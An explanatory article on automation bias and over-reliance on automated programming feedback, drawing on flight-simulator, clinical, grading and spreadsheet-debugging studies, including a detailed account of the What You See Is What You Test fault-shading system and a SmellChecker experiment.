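# Automation bias and over-trust in automated programming feedback

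## What is automation bias, and when is trust in a tool too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself, even when other evidence contradicts the aid. In programming, for example, it can affect someone checking a spreadsheet that estimates the cost of a project. Nine of the spreadsheet's 50 formulas contain a fault, meaning an incorrect part that causes a wrong result. A checking tool colours cells whose formulas resemble known faults. It colours four cells, all of them faulty. The user looks at them, agrees and closes the file. The cost estimate is still wrong because five faulty formulas remain in uncoloured cells. Mukhtar, Hofer and colleagues (2021), in *Spreadsheet Debugging*, set people this task, and almost everyone in one group found exactly the four coloured faults.

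The tool gave no wrong advice here. The user took the lack of colour to mean that the other cells were correct, but nothing in the tool's output justified that conclusion.

In *Automation*, a research report for NASA on simulated flight and other tasks, Skitka distinguished two errors that can follow from the bias. An omission error is overlooking a problem because the tool did not flag it, as with the five uncoloured cells. A commission error is doing something wrong because the tool advised it. The user would have made one by "repairing" a correct formula that the checker had coloured. Skitka's definition of commission errors includes both people who never look at the other evidence and people who look at it but follow the tool anyway. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, still define automation bias in much the same way for current AI systems, as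 relying too much on the output and discounting information that contradicts it.

Many kinds of people receive automated feedback on programs. End-user programmers have no training in software and write formulas or small programs to get other work done. Novices are learning to program, usually in a first course. Professional developers increasingly work with coding assistants, which use a large language model (a system that generates text and code) to suggest, explain or correct code. Some of these assistants are coding agents, which plan and make whole changes to a program and report back. Both errors can occur with every type of feedback.

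| Feedback | Commission error | Omission error |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured cells in a spreadsheet | "Repairing" a correct formula because its cell has a colour | Leaving a faulty formula because its cell has none |
| Marks from an autograder, i.e. software that marks answers or programs | Rewriting a right answer that got no marks | Keeping a wrong answer that got full marks |
| Hints from a tutoring system | Following a hint that leads away from the solution | Passing over a mistake that no hint mentions |
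| Warnings from a code analysis tool | Changing sound code to get rid of a warning | Taking a run without warnings as proof that the code works |
| Generated code | Accepting a function that computes the wrong thing | Not noticing a case that the code fails to handle |
| Chat answers | Applying a wrong explanation of a fault | Not looking for a second fault once the answer names one |

### Misses and false alarms

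The tool's errors need separate names from the user's. A miss is a mistake in the work that the tool fails to flag, such as a faulty formula that it leaves uncoloured or a wrong answer that an autograder marks right. A false alarm is correct work that the tool flags as wrong.

Designers can often reduce false alarms by accepting more misses, or the reverse. The checker that Mukhtar and colleagues used gives each formula a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be faulty, and colours the cell if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but produces more false alarms. Unless the scores separate faulty formulas from correct ones perfectly, no threshold eliminates both.

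Research papers usually call these errors "false positives" and "false negatives", but the terms have opposite meanings in two parts of the literature. A positive result means "there is a fault here" when the tool is a fault finder, but "this answer is correct" when it is a grader. *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2023), which covers students' short answers about code, uses the grader's meaning.

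| What happened | Fault finder (Mukhtar and colleagues) | Grader (Li and colleagues) | Plain term |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool passes incorrect work | False negative | False positive | Miss |
| The tool flags correct work | False positive | False negative | False alarm |

Mukhtar and colleagues and Li and colleagues both regard missed errors as the greater danger, but they can seem to disagree because they use "false positive" differently. Mukhtar and colleagues remark that false positives, meaning false alarms, are generally the less serious error. Li and colleagues use the term for wrong answers marked correct, and found that these harmed students' learning more consistently than false negatives did.

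### Why a high acceptance rate does not show over-trust

Trust is an attitude towards a tool, while reliance is what a person does with its output. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 papers on people who make decisions with AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that the two don't always match. Someone may distrust a system and still have to use it, or trust it highly just because it tends to agree with them. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how often the tool is right. If an assistant handles common tasks well and rare ones badly, a user with calibrated trust checks its work on the rare ones more carefully.

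Over-reliance means accepting a tool's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Over-reliance is measured by the share of wrong outputs that people accept, and under-reliance by the share of right outputs that they reject. To calculate either rate, an experimenter has to know which outputs are wrong or plant the errors beforehand.

The acceptance rate, the share of all outputs that people accept, is easier to collect, but it does not separate right outputs from wrong ones. The "switch fraction", which records how often people change their first answer to match the advice, has the same problem. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats such figures as descriptions of reliance, and treats whether the reliance was appropriate as a separate, harder question.

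In a hypothetical example, a tool is right on 90 of 100 items, and a user accepts 85 of the 90 right outputs and 4 of the 10 wrong ones. The acceptance rate is 89%, which could look like blind trust. The user accepted 40% of the wrong outputs (over-reliance) and rejected 5.6% of the right ones (under-reliance). The user must now solve the 11 rejected items alone. If half of those solutions are right, final accuracy is 85 + 5.5 = 90.5%. If four fifths are right, it is 85 + 8.8 = 93.8%. Accepting every output would have given 90%.

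Suppose a second user also accepts 89 outputs, but 80 of them are right and 9 are wrong. A user who rejected outputs at random would accept roughly the same mix.

| User | Acceptance rate | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Accuracy if half of the rejected items come out right | Accuracy if four fifths do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| First user | 89% | 40% | 5.6% | 90.5% | 93.8% |
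| Second user | 89% | 90% | 11.1% | 85.5% | 88.8% |

The second user would have done better by never questioning the tool. This user rejected 11 outputs, 10 of which were right, and so would have to get 10 of those 11 items right to break even. The first user rejected only 5 right answers and breaks even at 5 out of 11, or about 45%.

In general, if r is the tool's reliability, o the over-reliance rate, u the under-reliance rate and p the user's accuracy on rejected items, then

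final accuracy = r(1 − u) + p[r·u + (1 − r)(1 − o)].

The first term counts the correct outputs that the user keeps. The second counts the problems the user solves after rejecting an output, rightly or wrongly. When the tool is reliable, r is much larger than 1 − r, so a small rise in under-reliance can cancel out a large fall in over-reliance.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment whose participants were in a position close to the second user's. The AI's advice was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, which implies that they rejected about 28% of the right advice (under-reliance) and accepted about 61% of the wrong advice (over-reliance). They followed right advice or overrode wrong advice in roughly 64% of trials. Following every recommendation would have raised that to 75%, so they would have gained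 from accepting more of the advice overall, even though they already accepted most of the wrong advice. Interfaces with more detailed advice and explanations raised the rate of correct decisions from 61.8% to 66.9%, but only because people followed the advice more often, not because they got better at telling right advice from wrong.

Over-reliance rates aren't always comparable across papers because not all papers count the same cases. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only cases in which a person starts with a correct answer, receives wrong advice and changes to it. The broader rate also includes people who start with a wrong answer and keep it after equally wrong advice. They accepted a wrong output, but the advice may have had no effect. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams that answered questions with AI help, reports 1.7% over-reliance and 3.9% under-reliance. The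 1.7% is the share of initially correct answers that the AI led people to abandon, so it isn't comparable to the 40% in the example above. The rate rose above 10% when two AI systems agreed on the same wrong answer.

Neither rate identifies a cause. Alberdi and colleagues (2009), who reviewed the errors people make with computer support, objected to the word "over-reliance" for this reason. They argued that it encourages a wrong diagnosis, which leads organisations to adopt training or new procedures that leave some of the causes untouched. The objection is fair. A developer may accept a faulty function out of excessive trust or for lack of time to test it before a deadline, and both cases count equally towards the over-reliance rate.

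### When does checking pay?

Complacency is checking a tool less than its error rate warrants. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded from earlier experiments that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects both experts and beginners, and that simple practice does not eliminate it. The definition does not specify how much checking is warranted, and a good tool used for a small task may need none.

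A simple rule illustrates this. A check pays when

(1 − r) · d · L > c.

Here r is again the tool's reliability, d is the chance that a check finds an existing error, L is the loss from an undetected error, and c is the time and effort that the check takes. The left side is the average loss that one check prevents, because a check prevents a loss only when the output is wrong and the check reveals the error.

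Suppose that a check takes 2 minutes and finds half of all errors (d = 0.5), and that an undetected error adds 60 minutes of later work. If the tool is right 90% of the time, a check saves an average of 0.10 × 0.5 × 60 = 3 minutes of later work, more than the 2 minutes it takes. If the tool is right 97% of the time, a check saves only 0.03 × 0.5 × 60 = 0.9 minutes. The time saved equals the time spent when the tool is right about 93% of the time. Above that level, it is reasonable for a user to skip the check, even though some errors will get through.

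The other quantities matter as much as reliability. If an error in the more reliable tool's output would waste a 480-minute working day, the average saving rises to 7.2 minutes and the check is worthwhile again. If the user is a novice who would recognise only one error in ten, checking the less reliable tool saves 0.6 minutes and is no longer worthwhile. Telling this novice to check more often would be poor advice unless the novice also gets a better way to check.

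The value of r should be specific to the output in question, because an average over the tool's whole history can mislead. In the spreadsheet at the beginning, 5 of the 46 uncoloured formulas were faulty, so an uncoloured formula was correct only 89% of the time. All the coloured cells were faulty, but a user who noticed this learned nothing about the uncoloured ones. Evidence about a single output can also change r. If a tool is right 97% of the time but one of its totals does not match the invoice, the chance that this total is right may be no better than 50%. With the original figures, a two-minute check would then save 15 minutes on average. Accepting that total unchecked would be automation bias, although accepting an ordinary output of the same tool unchecked would not.

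People seem to respond roughly to effort and stakes. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort. Raees and Papangelis report that people over-rely less when a right answer matters more to them, for example when they want to avoid sending an unprofessional email to a boss rather than judge the mood of a tweet. But in the annotation experiment, people with a more favourable attitude to AI also made fewer corrections. Such an attitude doesn't change the tool's reliability or the effort a check takes, but it can change how reliable people believe the tool is, and a user who applies the rule with too high a value of r will check too little.

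The rule is only an illustration, since few users could put numbers on d or L. It leaves out the time needed to fix an error after finding it, and the risk that a check leads someone to reject a correct output, as the first user did five times. It also assumes that the person who spends time checking is the one who bears the loss from a missed error, but a developer who skips a two-minute check may leave the hour of later work to a colleague. For students, checking has a further benefit that L doesn't include, because working out whether an answer is right is part of learning to program.

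## What did experiments in cockpits and clinics find?

Researchers first measured automation bias in flight simulators. People could usually check whether the aid was right by glancing at another part of the screen, but they still made many errors.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known of these experiments in *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* (1999), and Skitka's NASA report gives the detailed counts. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. Their most demanding task was to keep a marker on a moving target with a joystick. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do, while the others had only the map and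 the gauges.

The experimenters told the first group that the aid was not completely reliable, but that the map and gauges were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong direction on six more.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of them (3%). Both groups had the same tasks and instruments, so general inattention can't explain the difference. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directions (65%), although the map or a gauge contradicted each one. Nearly a quarter of the aided students followed all six, and only one followed none.

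Even so, the aid improved performance overall:

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 that it missed or got wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid added about 11 correct responses and took away about 6. If people had responded the same way to a less reliable aid, it would have stopped helping once it failed on roughly one event in five.

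On average, the students underestimated the aid's reliability. They thought that it announced 81% of events and that 82% of its directions were right, while the true figure was 94% for both. Their view of their own job seems to have mattered more. Those who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for monitoring made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). But they answered these questions after the flights, so some may have been explaining their behaviour in hindsight.

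Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that a real fire would also show on five other indicators. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

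### Wrong advice to clinicians

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) reviewed 74 studies from healthcare and other fields. It combined the few that were similar enough and estimated that wrong advice from clinical decision support (software that suggests diagnoses or treatments) raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%).

This is a relative increase. If clinicians working alone got 40% of a set of hard cases wrong, wrong advice would raise that to about 50%. In the flight experiment, the rate of missed events rose more than tenfold, but it started from 3%, because anyone who was looking could easily notice the events. Goddard and colleagues also point out that most research found better overall performance with decision support, as in the flight experiment.

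Some individual studies found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced radiologists. Part of the drop reflects the loss of useful help, because the comparison is with correct suggestions rather than unaided reading. The results still show that wrong suggestions can lead experienced specialists to make serious errors on a task from their own profession.

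*Black Box Warning* (2023) cites a study of automated heart readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. According to the article, clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drug treatment.

Not every experiment finds automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found evidence of it and four that didn't. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own field. Many of the others paid online workers to do tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether an offender would commit another crime. Some of the published effect may therefore come from people who had little reason to try hard, but that can't explain the results for the radiologists or the pilots.

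### Where attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argue that complacency and automation bias both come from how people distribute their attention. Someone with several tasks gives less attention to the one a machine seems to handle well. Looking away has no bad consequences until the machine fails, and it leaves more time for the other tasks, so the person gradually looks even less. They call this "learned carelessness".

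An omission error follows when nobody looks at the gauge. Parasuraman and Manzey also use attention to explain why some people make errors after looking at the contradicting information, which they saw but did not take in. Records of what someone opened or clicked on would therefore overstate how much that person checked.

Workload matters because other tasks take attention away from monitoring. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had people monitor an automated system in a flight simulation. Participants missed many of the system's failures when they also had to steer and manage fuel, but detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task. In the 1999 experiment, the aid did not reduce workload. Students who had it were no better at tracking the target and found the session just as difficult as those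 without it.

Like complacency, automation bias affects experts too. Parasuraman and Manzey add that it occurs in teams as well as individuals, and that training or instructions can't prevent it. A second experiment in Skitka's report, which used the same simulation with 144 students working alone or in pairs, partly supports this. Working in pairs made no significant difference to either kind of error. Telling students that they must verify every direction did not help significantly, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each message. But teaching students about omission and commission errors beforehand did reduce commission errors. Those students followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong directions, compared with 3.84 after the normal instructions.

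The same training had no effect on omission errors. One likely reason is that a wrong direction from the aid gives people something to check at a particular moment, but when the aid misses an event, they have no cue for when or where to look. The spreadsheet user with five faulty formulas in uncoloured cells had the same difficulty.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Bainbridge described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay on industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because people are unreliable at it, and then ask a person to make sure the machine does it properly. But when almost nothing happens on a display, even a motivated person can't keep watching it effectively for more than about half an hour. The person's skills also fade without practice, although the person needs them when the machine fails. Bainbridge concluded that the most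 successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

Later experiments support the point about vigilance. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh compared automation of constant reliability with automation whose reliability kept changing. After about 20 minutes, people overseeing the constant system detected far fewer failures. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested the level of reliability rather than its steadiness, and found that people were worse at detecting failures when the system was more reliable.

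People can miss things because they are rare, even when there is no machine to trust. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in pictures of cluttered objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Someone who reviews the output of a very reliable automated system is in a similar position, because most of the output contains no errors.

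A more reliable tool can still be the better choice, even if its users catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose one tool makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs and its users catch 60, leaving 40. A more reliable tool makes 10 errors in 1,000 outputs and its users catch only 2, leaving 8. But a company that switched to the second tool and still expected reviewers to catch 60% of errors would plan for 4 remaining errors and get 8, which matters if a single error can do serious harm.

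### Why people sometimes reject good advice

Other experiments found that people trust machines too little. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do. Some participants first watched a statistical model make forecasts and saw how far off they were. Everyone then chose whether to tie their bonus to the model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model err chose it less often, even if they had also seen it do better than a human.

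Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported the opposite tendency in *Algorithm appreciation*. They gave people advice on numerical questions, such as the weight of a person in a photograph, and varied only the stated source. People moved their estimates further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. The preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals with forecasting experience relied less on the algorithm than ordinary participants did, which made their estimates less accurate.

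Recent work on AI has also found under-use. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists AI predictions, which did not improve their performance on average. This was partly because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, and partly because they treated the AI's reading and their own as independent evidence. If both readings draw on the same image, the same feature can mislead both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

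The two tendencies can occur in the same task. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people responded too little to AI predictions but also made less effort when the AI was confident. They therefore gain less from good advice and are less likely to notice when the AI is confident but wrong.

Much of the apparent conflict between these results comes from differences in what people had to decide. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people a forecaster's errors before asking them to choose a forecaster. The students in the flight simulator handled one message at a time while doing another task, and had to discover the aid's errors themselves. People tend to turn against a tool when they can see that it was wrong and they trust an alternative, usually their own judgement. They tend to follow it when they don't recognise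 the error, have little attention to spare or doubt that they could do better. This is an inference from experiments with very different tasks, but it explains how a programmer could abandon one assistant after seeing it fail once and still accept faulty code from its replacement.

### Do people defer to AI more than to other people?

Two large recent experiments tested how people review wrong outputs that they believe an AI produced. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2,784-person annotation experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite. Participants saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure "according to the AI" above it, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had in fact prepared the figures by hand, so they controlled every error. They measured performance on the last seven tables, where four of the figures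 were wrong.

People corrected far fewer errors when recognising them required an understanding of the reporting rules. They corrected only 31% of these errors, compared with 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the rules, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly. Many of the accepted errors therefore probably reflect lack of knowledge more than deference to the AI.

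The first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. This made no meaningful difference to how participants judged the remaining seven. Beck and colleagues suggest that people either already had firm beliefs about AI or judged each figure afresh. Three good or bad outputs were apparently too few to produce the reliability and aversion effects described above, which limits those findings. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants did not help either.

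Half of the participants had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a figure. The extra effort led them to correct fewer wrong figures, but also to reject fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors.

Participants with a negative view of AI were more accurate, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong figures, though they also rejected more correct ones. Because four of the seven figures were wrong, a general tendency to reject figures was bound to improve accuracy. The same tendency could lower accuracy with a much more reliable tool.

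Because Beck and colleagues attributed every figure to an AI, their experiment can't show whether people would have treated a colleague's figures differently. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos made that comparison with 1,339 teachers in Greece in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026). Each teacher saw a student's work in five parts, a list showing which parts were right, and a mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI had. The mark was either too harsh, for work with four parts right that deserved an 8, or too lenient, for work with one part right that deserved a 2. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the deserved one.

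A teacher who left the mark at 5 would have been 3 points off in either version. For the harsh mark, teachers were off by an average of 1.38 points when a colleague had supposedly given it and 1.58 points when an AI had. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22% (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). The AI label therefore led teachers to correct an unfairly low mark by less. But most of the remaining error also occurred with a human label, so most of it can't be due to automation.

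For the lenient mark, teachers were 1.93 points off with the human label and 1.81 with the AI label, a difference that was not statistically significant. The label may still have had an effect, because the confidence interval, from −0.63 to 0.41, includes a difference as large as the one for harsh marks. In a combined analysis of both versions, however, the AI label widened the gap significantly more for harsh marks than for lenient ones.

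It is less clear why harshness should matter. Goulas and colleagues suggest that a strict mark makes an AI seem competent, and in their statistical analysis perceived ability accounts for much of the effect. But the teachers rated the grader's ability only after giving their own mark, and on average they rated the human grader above the AI in both versions. In an interview for *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), Megalokonomou concluded that distrust had not made the teachers more vigilant.

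Goulas and colleagues found that the AI label had a clear effect on harsh marks among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those who considered themselves good with technology. They found no significant effect among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree or those less confident with technology. The comparison is tentative because some of these groups' confidence intervals overlap, but it doesn't support the idea that people who know technology well are better at overruling it. The task was also easier than real marking, because teachers had a list showing which answers were right and could have counted them to work out the correct mark.

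## Do spreadsheet users trust automated error checking too much?

People who check a spreadsheet seldom have a list of right answers, so a tool that points to likely faults can save them a long search. It can also lead them to stop searching too early. In an experiment by Mukhtar and colleagues, people with a checking tool found fewer faults than people without one. An older system, What You See Is What You Test, calculates its advice from the user's own judgements, so a user who judges wrongly gets worse advice.

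### How What You See Is What You Test works

A group at Oregon State University developed the system for end-user programmers, who may not want to learn about software testing. The first version ran in Forms/3, a research spreadsheet language. Burnett, Fisher and Rothermel, in *A Methodology to Improve Dependability in Spreadsheets*, show the same features in Excel. The user tests the spreadsheet while building it:

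1. Every cell with a formula starts with a red border, which means that it is untested. Cells that hold only a typed-in value take no part.
2. When a value looks right, the user puts a checkmark in a small box at the corner of the cell. A right value depends on the cells that feed into it, so the checkmark counts as a test of those cells too.
3. The borders of all these cells change from red through purple to blue as the tests cover more of the links between formulas. A blue border means that the tests have covered all of a cell's links.
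4. When a value looks wrong, the user puts an X-mark in the box instead. The system then shades the inside of every formula cell that contributed to the value. A darker red means that the cell is more likely to contain the fault.
5. The shading changes immediately whenever the user adds a mark or edits a formula.

The border shows how thoroughly the user has tested a cell, much as coverage displays do for professional programmers. It doesn't show that the formula is right, so a faulty cell's border can still turn blue if the user gives a wrong value a checkmark.

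Prabhakararao, Cook and colleagues (2003), in *Strategies and Behaviors of End-User Programmers with Interactive Fault Localization*, give the formula for the shading:

likelihood = max(1, 2 × X-marks − checkmarks)

It counts only the marks that reach the cell. A mark can reach the cell from any other cell that uses its value, directly or indirectly, unless a mark of the opposite kind blocks the path.

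| X-marks | Score | Shading |
|---|---|---|
| None on the cell or on any cell that uses it | – | None |
| Some, but checkmarks block them all | – | Very low |
| At least one reaches the cell | 1–2 | Low |
| At least one reaches the cell | 3–4 | Medium |
| At least one reaches the cell | 5–9 | High |
| At least one reaches the cell | 10 or more | Very high |

Blocking narrows the search for faults. If a course total is wrong but the quiz average that feeds into it is right, the fault probably lies elsewhere, so the cells behind the quiz average should be paler. X-marks also block checkmarks, because two faults can cancel each other out and produce a correct total. Without blocking, a checkmark on that total would make both faulty cells look safer than they are.

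The designers expected users to make some mistakes, so every cell that contributed to an X-marked value keeps at least a faint shade, no matter how many checkmarks the user adds. A mistaken checkmark can still make a faulty cell much paler.

### Mistakes that come back as advice

Suppose one cell in a payroll spreadsheet calculates the overtime rate, and the pay of five employees depends on it. Its formula is faulty, so all five pay figures are wrong. The user notices three of them and gives each an X-mark. The rate cell scores 2 × 3 = 6, which is high. The other two look plausible, so the user gives them checkmarks. The score falls to 6 − 2 = 4, which is medium.

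The faulty cell may now be paler than a correct one. If the three X-marked employees belong to the same department, another cell might calculate a bonus that only they receive. Its formula is right, but it still scores 6 because the two mistaken checkmarks don't affect its score.

| Marks on the five wrong pay figures | Overtime rate (faulty) | Department bonus (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 X-marks | 6, high | 6, high |
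| 3 X-marks and 2 mistaken checkmarks | 4, medium | 6, high |
| 5 X-marks | 10, very high | 6, high |

A user who starts with the darkest cell would look at the bonus first. In this case, the shading partly reflects the user's own mistake, even though it looks like independent evidence about the spreadsheet.

A checkmark on the faulty cell itself does more damage, because it blocks every X-mark further along and reduces the shading to very low. This happened to one participant in the study by Prabhakararao and colleagues, in which ten business students thought aloud while trying to correct two spreadsheets with five planted faults each. Five of the students had the shading and five did not.

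The participant had put a checkmark on a faulty cell that calculated the weighted midterm mark. He later noticed that the course total was wrong and gave it an X-mark. The total then had the darkest shade, although its formula was correct, while the faulty cell was as pale as the correct cells beside it. Without the mistaken checkmark, the faulty cell would have been as dark as the total. He took more than six minutes to find the fault. Another participant in a similar situation did nothing for nearly seven minutes.

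### How often users made such mistakes

*Interactive, Visual Fault Localization Support for End-User Programmers* (Ruthruff, Prabhakararao and colleagues, 2004) gives the full counts for the same study. The five people with shading placed 241 checkmarks, 11 of them wrong, and 15 X-marks, all correct, for an error rate of 4.3% across all testing decisions. Four of the wrong checkmarks combined with X-marks to produce misleading shading, which disrupted the work of three people. *Six Challenges in Supporting End-User Debugging* (Ruthruff and Burnett, 2005) reports this as an effect on 60% of participants, but each of the five people accounts for 20 percentage points.

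A larger experiment found more mistakes. In *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization for End-User Programmers*, Ruthruff, Burnett and Rothermel (2005) gave 20 students without programming experience a gradebook and a payroll spreadsheet, each with five faults that real end users had made. They report that just under 25% of the students' testing decisions were wrong and that the wrong decisions affected 74% of debugging sessions. A session ran from the first time a student marked a value as wrong to the last mark before the student edited a formula.

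The 25% does not fit the more detailed figures in the same paper:

| Spreadsheet | Wrong checkmarks | Wrong X-marks |
|---|---|---|
| Gradebook | 9.0% | 6.0% |
| Payroll, the harder one | 20.6% | 3.3% |

No average of these four rates can exceed 20.6%, so the headline figure must be an error or measure something else. The detailed rates are safer to rely on. At least for checkmarks, they are still well above the first study's 4.3%.

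The 74% is the share of sessions with at least one wrong mark, whether or not the student lost time because of it, whereas the earlier 60% is the share of people whose search visibly suffered.

To measure the effect of the wrong marks, the researchers replayed the students' recorded marks through nine variants of the shading method. They scored each variant by subtracting the average shade of the correct cells from that of the faulty ones, counting only shaded cells, so a positive score means the faulty cells were darker on average. In the gradebook, a variant that only counted marks scored 0.27 at the end of all sessions, but −0.11 in sessions with a wrong mark, where the correct cells were slightly darker on average. A variant that based each cell's shade only on the cells directly using its value fell less, from 0.79 to 0.59, so a different way of combining the marks can reduce the effect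 of wrong ones.

More marks did not always improve the advice. For the gradebook, all nine variants separated faulty from correct cells less well at the end of a session than after the first X-mark. Ruthruff and colleagues suggest that the students' mistakes may be the reason. The replay measured only the shading, so it can't show whether the students would have found more faults with a better variant.

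### Are people reluctant to contradict a spreadsheet?

In the first study, all 11 mistakes were wrong checkmarks. Prabhakararao and colleagues suggest that people hesitate to contradict a computer's calculation and use an X-mark only when they are sure. That would be a form of automation bias towards the spreadsheet itself, since users would assume its values were right until they could show otherwise.

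The count alone is weak evidence for this. Even if X-marks had been wrong as often as checkmarks (4.6%), there would have been about an even chance of seeing no wrong ones among 15. The participants' comments while working are more informative. Ten times, a participant with the shading expressed doubt about a value but gave it a checkmark anyway. One explained, "I think that one's right for now." He also placed an X-mark on another cell, then withdrew it because he was unsure. The payroll figures from the 2005 experiment suggest the same conclusion.

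Effort may also explain part of the difference. A checkmark lets the user move on, but one participant said an X-mark "just means I have to go back to do more work". Someone could avoid X-marks for this reason without trusting the spreadsheet.

Phalgune wrote a master's thesis on the mistakes that users make in debugging and how they interact with algorithms for locating faults, according to Oregon State University's *Forms/3 Theses*. Phalgune, Kissinger and colleagues published part of the work in 2005 as *Garbage In, Garbage Out?*, where they call such errors "oracle mistakes". In software testing, an oracle is whatever determines whether an output is right. Professional testers may have a specification or a set of known results to check against, but users of What You See Is What You Test often had only their own impression of whether a number looked right.

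### Why the designers feared too little trust

The designers worried more that users would ignore the shading than that they would trust it blindly. Ruthruff and colleagues expected that people whom the shading led to a correct formula would not understand what had gone wrong and would stop believing the shading. Every contributing cell was kept at least faintly shaded partly because users who searched all the shaded cells without finding the fault might give up on the system.

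People might also never start using the feature. Ruthruff and Burnett rely on Blackwell's model of attention investment, in which people weigh the effort of using a feature against its likely benefits and risks. Someone who wants to finish a budget has to learn what an X-mark does, decide where to put one and interpret the colours, and may still inspect the wrong formulas. The benefit may become clear only after several marks.

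The first study gave this concern some support. One of the five people with shading forgot about X-marks altogether. Another placed a single X-mark, on a cell that depended only on typed-in values. The system never shades typed-in values, so only the cell he had marked changed colour. He learned nothing from this and did not try again in that task. The other three kept using X-marks, but mostly when they were stuck.

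Once the shading appeared, people searched only the shaded cells, and 77% of their searches began at the darkest one. This often worked well. One participant who was stuck on the payroll spreadsheet placed his first X-mark there and then corrected the last three faults in seven minutes. Across both groups, people found 16 faults that were in a different cell from the wrong value they had noticed. They found all of them by following the links between cells, which the shading encourages, rather than by looking through formulas at random.

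Users looking for the cause of a particular wrong value could also reasonably ignore the unshaded cells, because those cells had not contributed to it. Unshaded cells could still contain other faults, but users would have to notice another wrong value to get shading for those. In the checking tool used in the experiment by Mukhtar and colleagues, by contrast, a cell without colour may be the cause of the wrong result.

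### What happened when a checker missed five faults

Their tool, SmellChecker, needs no marks from the user. It is a machine-learning model trained on formulas from spreadsheets with known faults. It calculates a score for each formula from more than 60 measurements, such as how many cells the formula refers to and how many functions it contains. The score determines whether the formula's cell gets a colour.

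The project cost spreadsheet came from the files of the energy company Enron. It already contained one fault, and Mukhtar and colleagues added eight more. They then set the tool to colour only four of the nine.

The study recruited 59 people through Prolific, a paid research website, and randomly assigned them to three groups. Participants used the online version of Excel, where they read a short description of the spreadsheet and commented on every cell they thought was faulty. They did not have to repair anything, and they decided when they had finished.

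One group had no checking tool. A second had the tool and a manual, which mentioned that the tool might not find all faults. A third had the same tool and manual, plus two warnings. Before starting, this group had to tick a box to confirm that the tool detected only certain types of faults and that they would not rely on it alone. When they clicked to finish, they saw a reminder that some faults might not have a colour, and could return to the spreadsheet.

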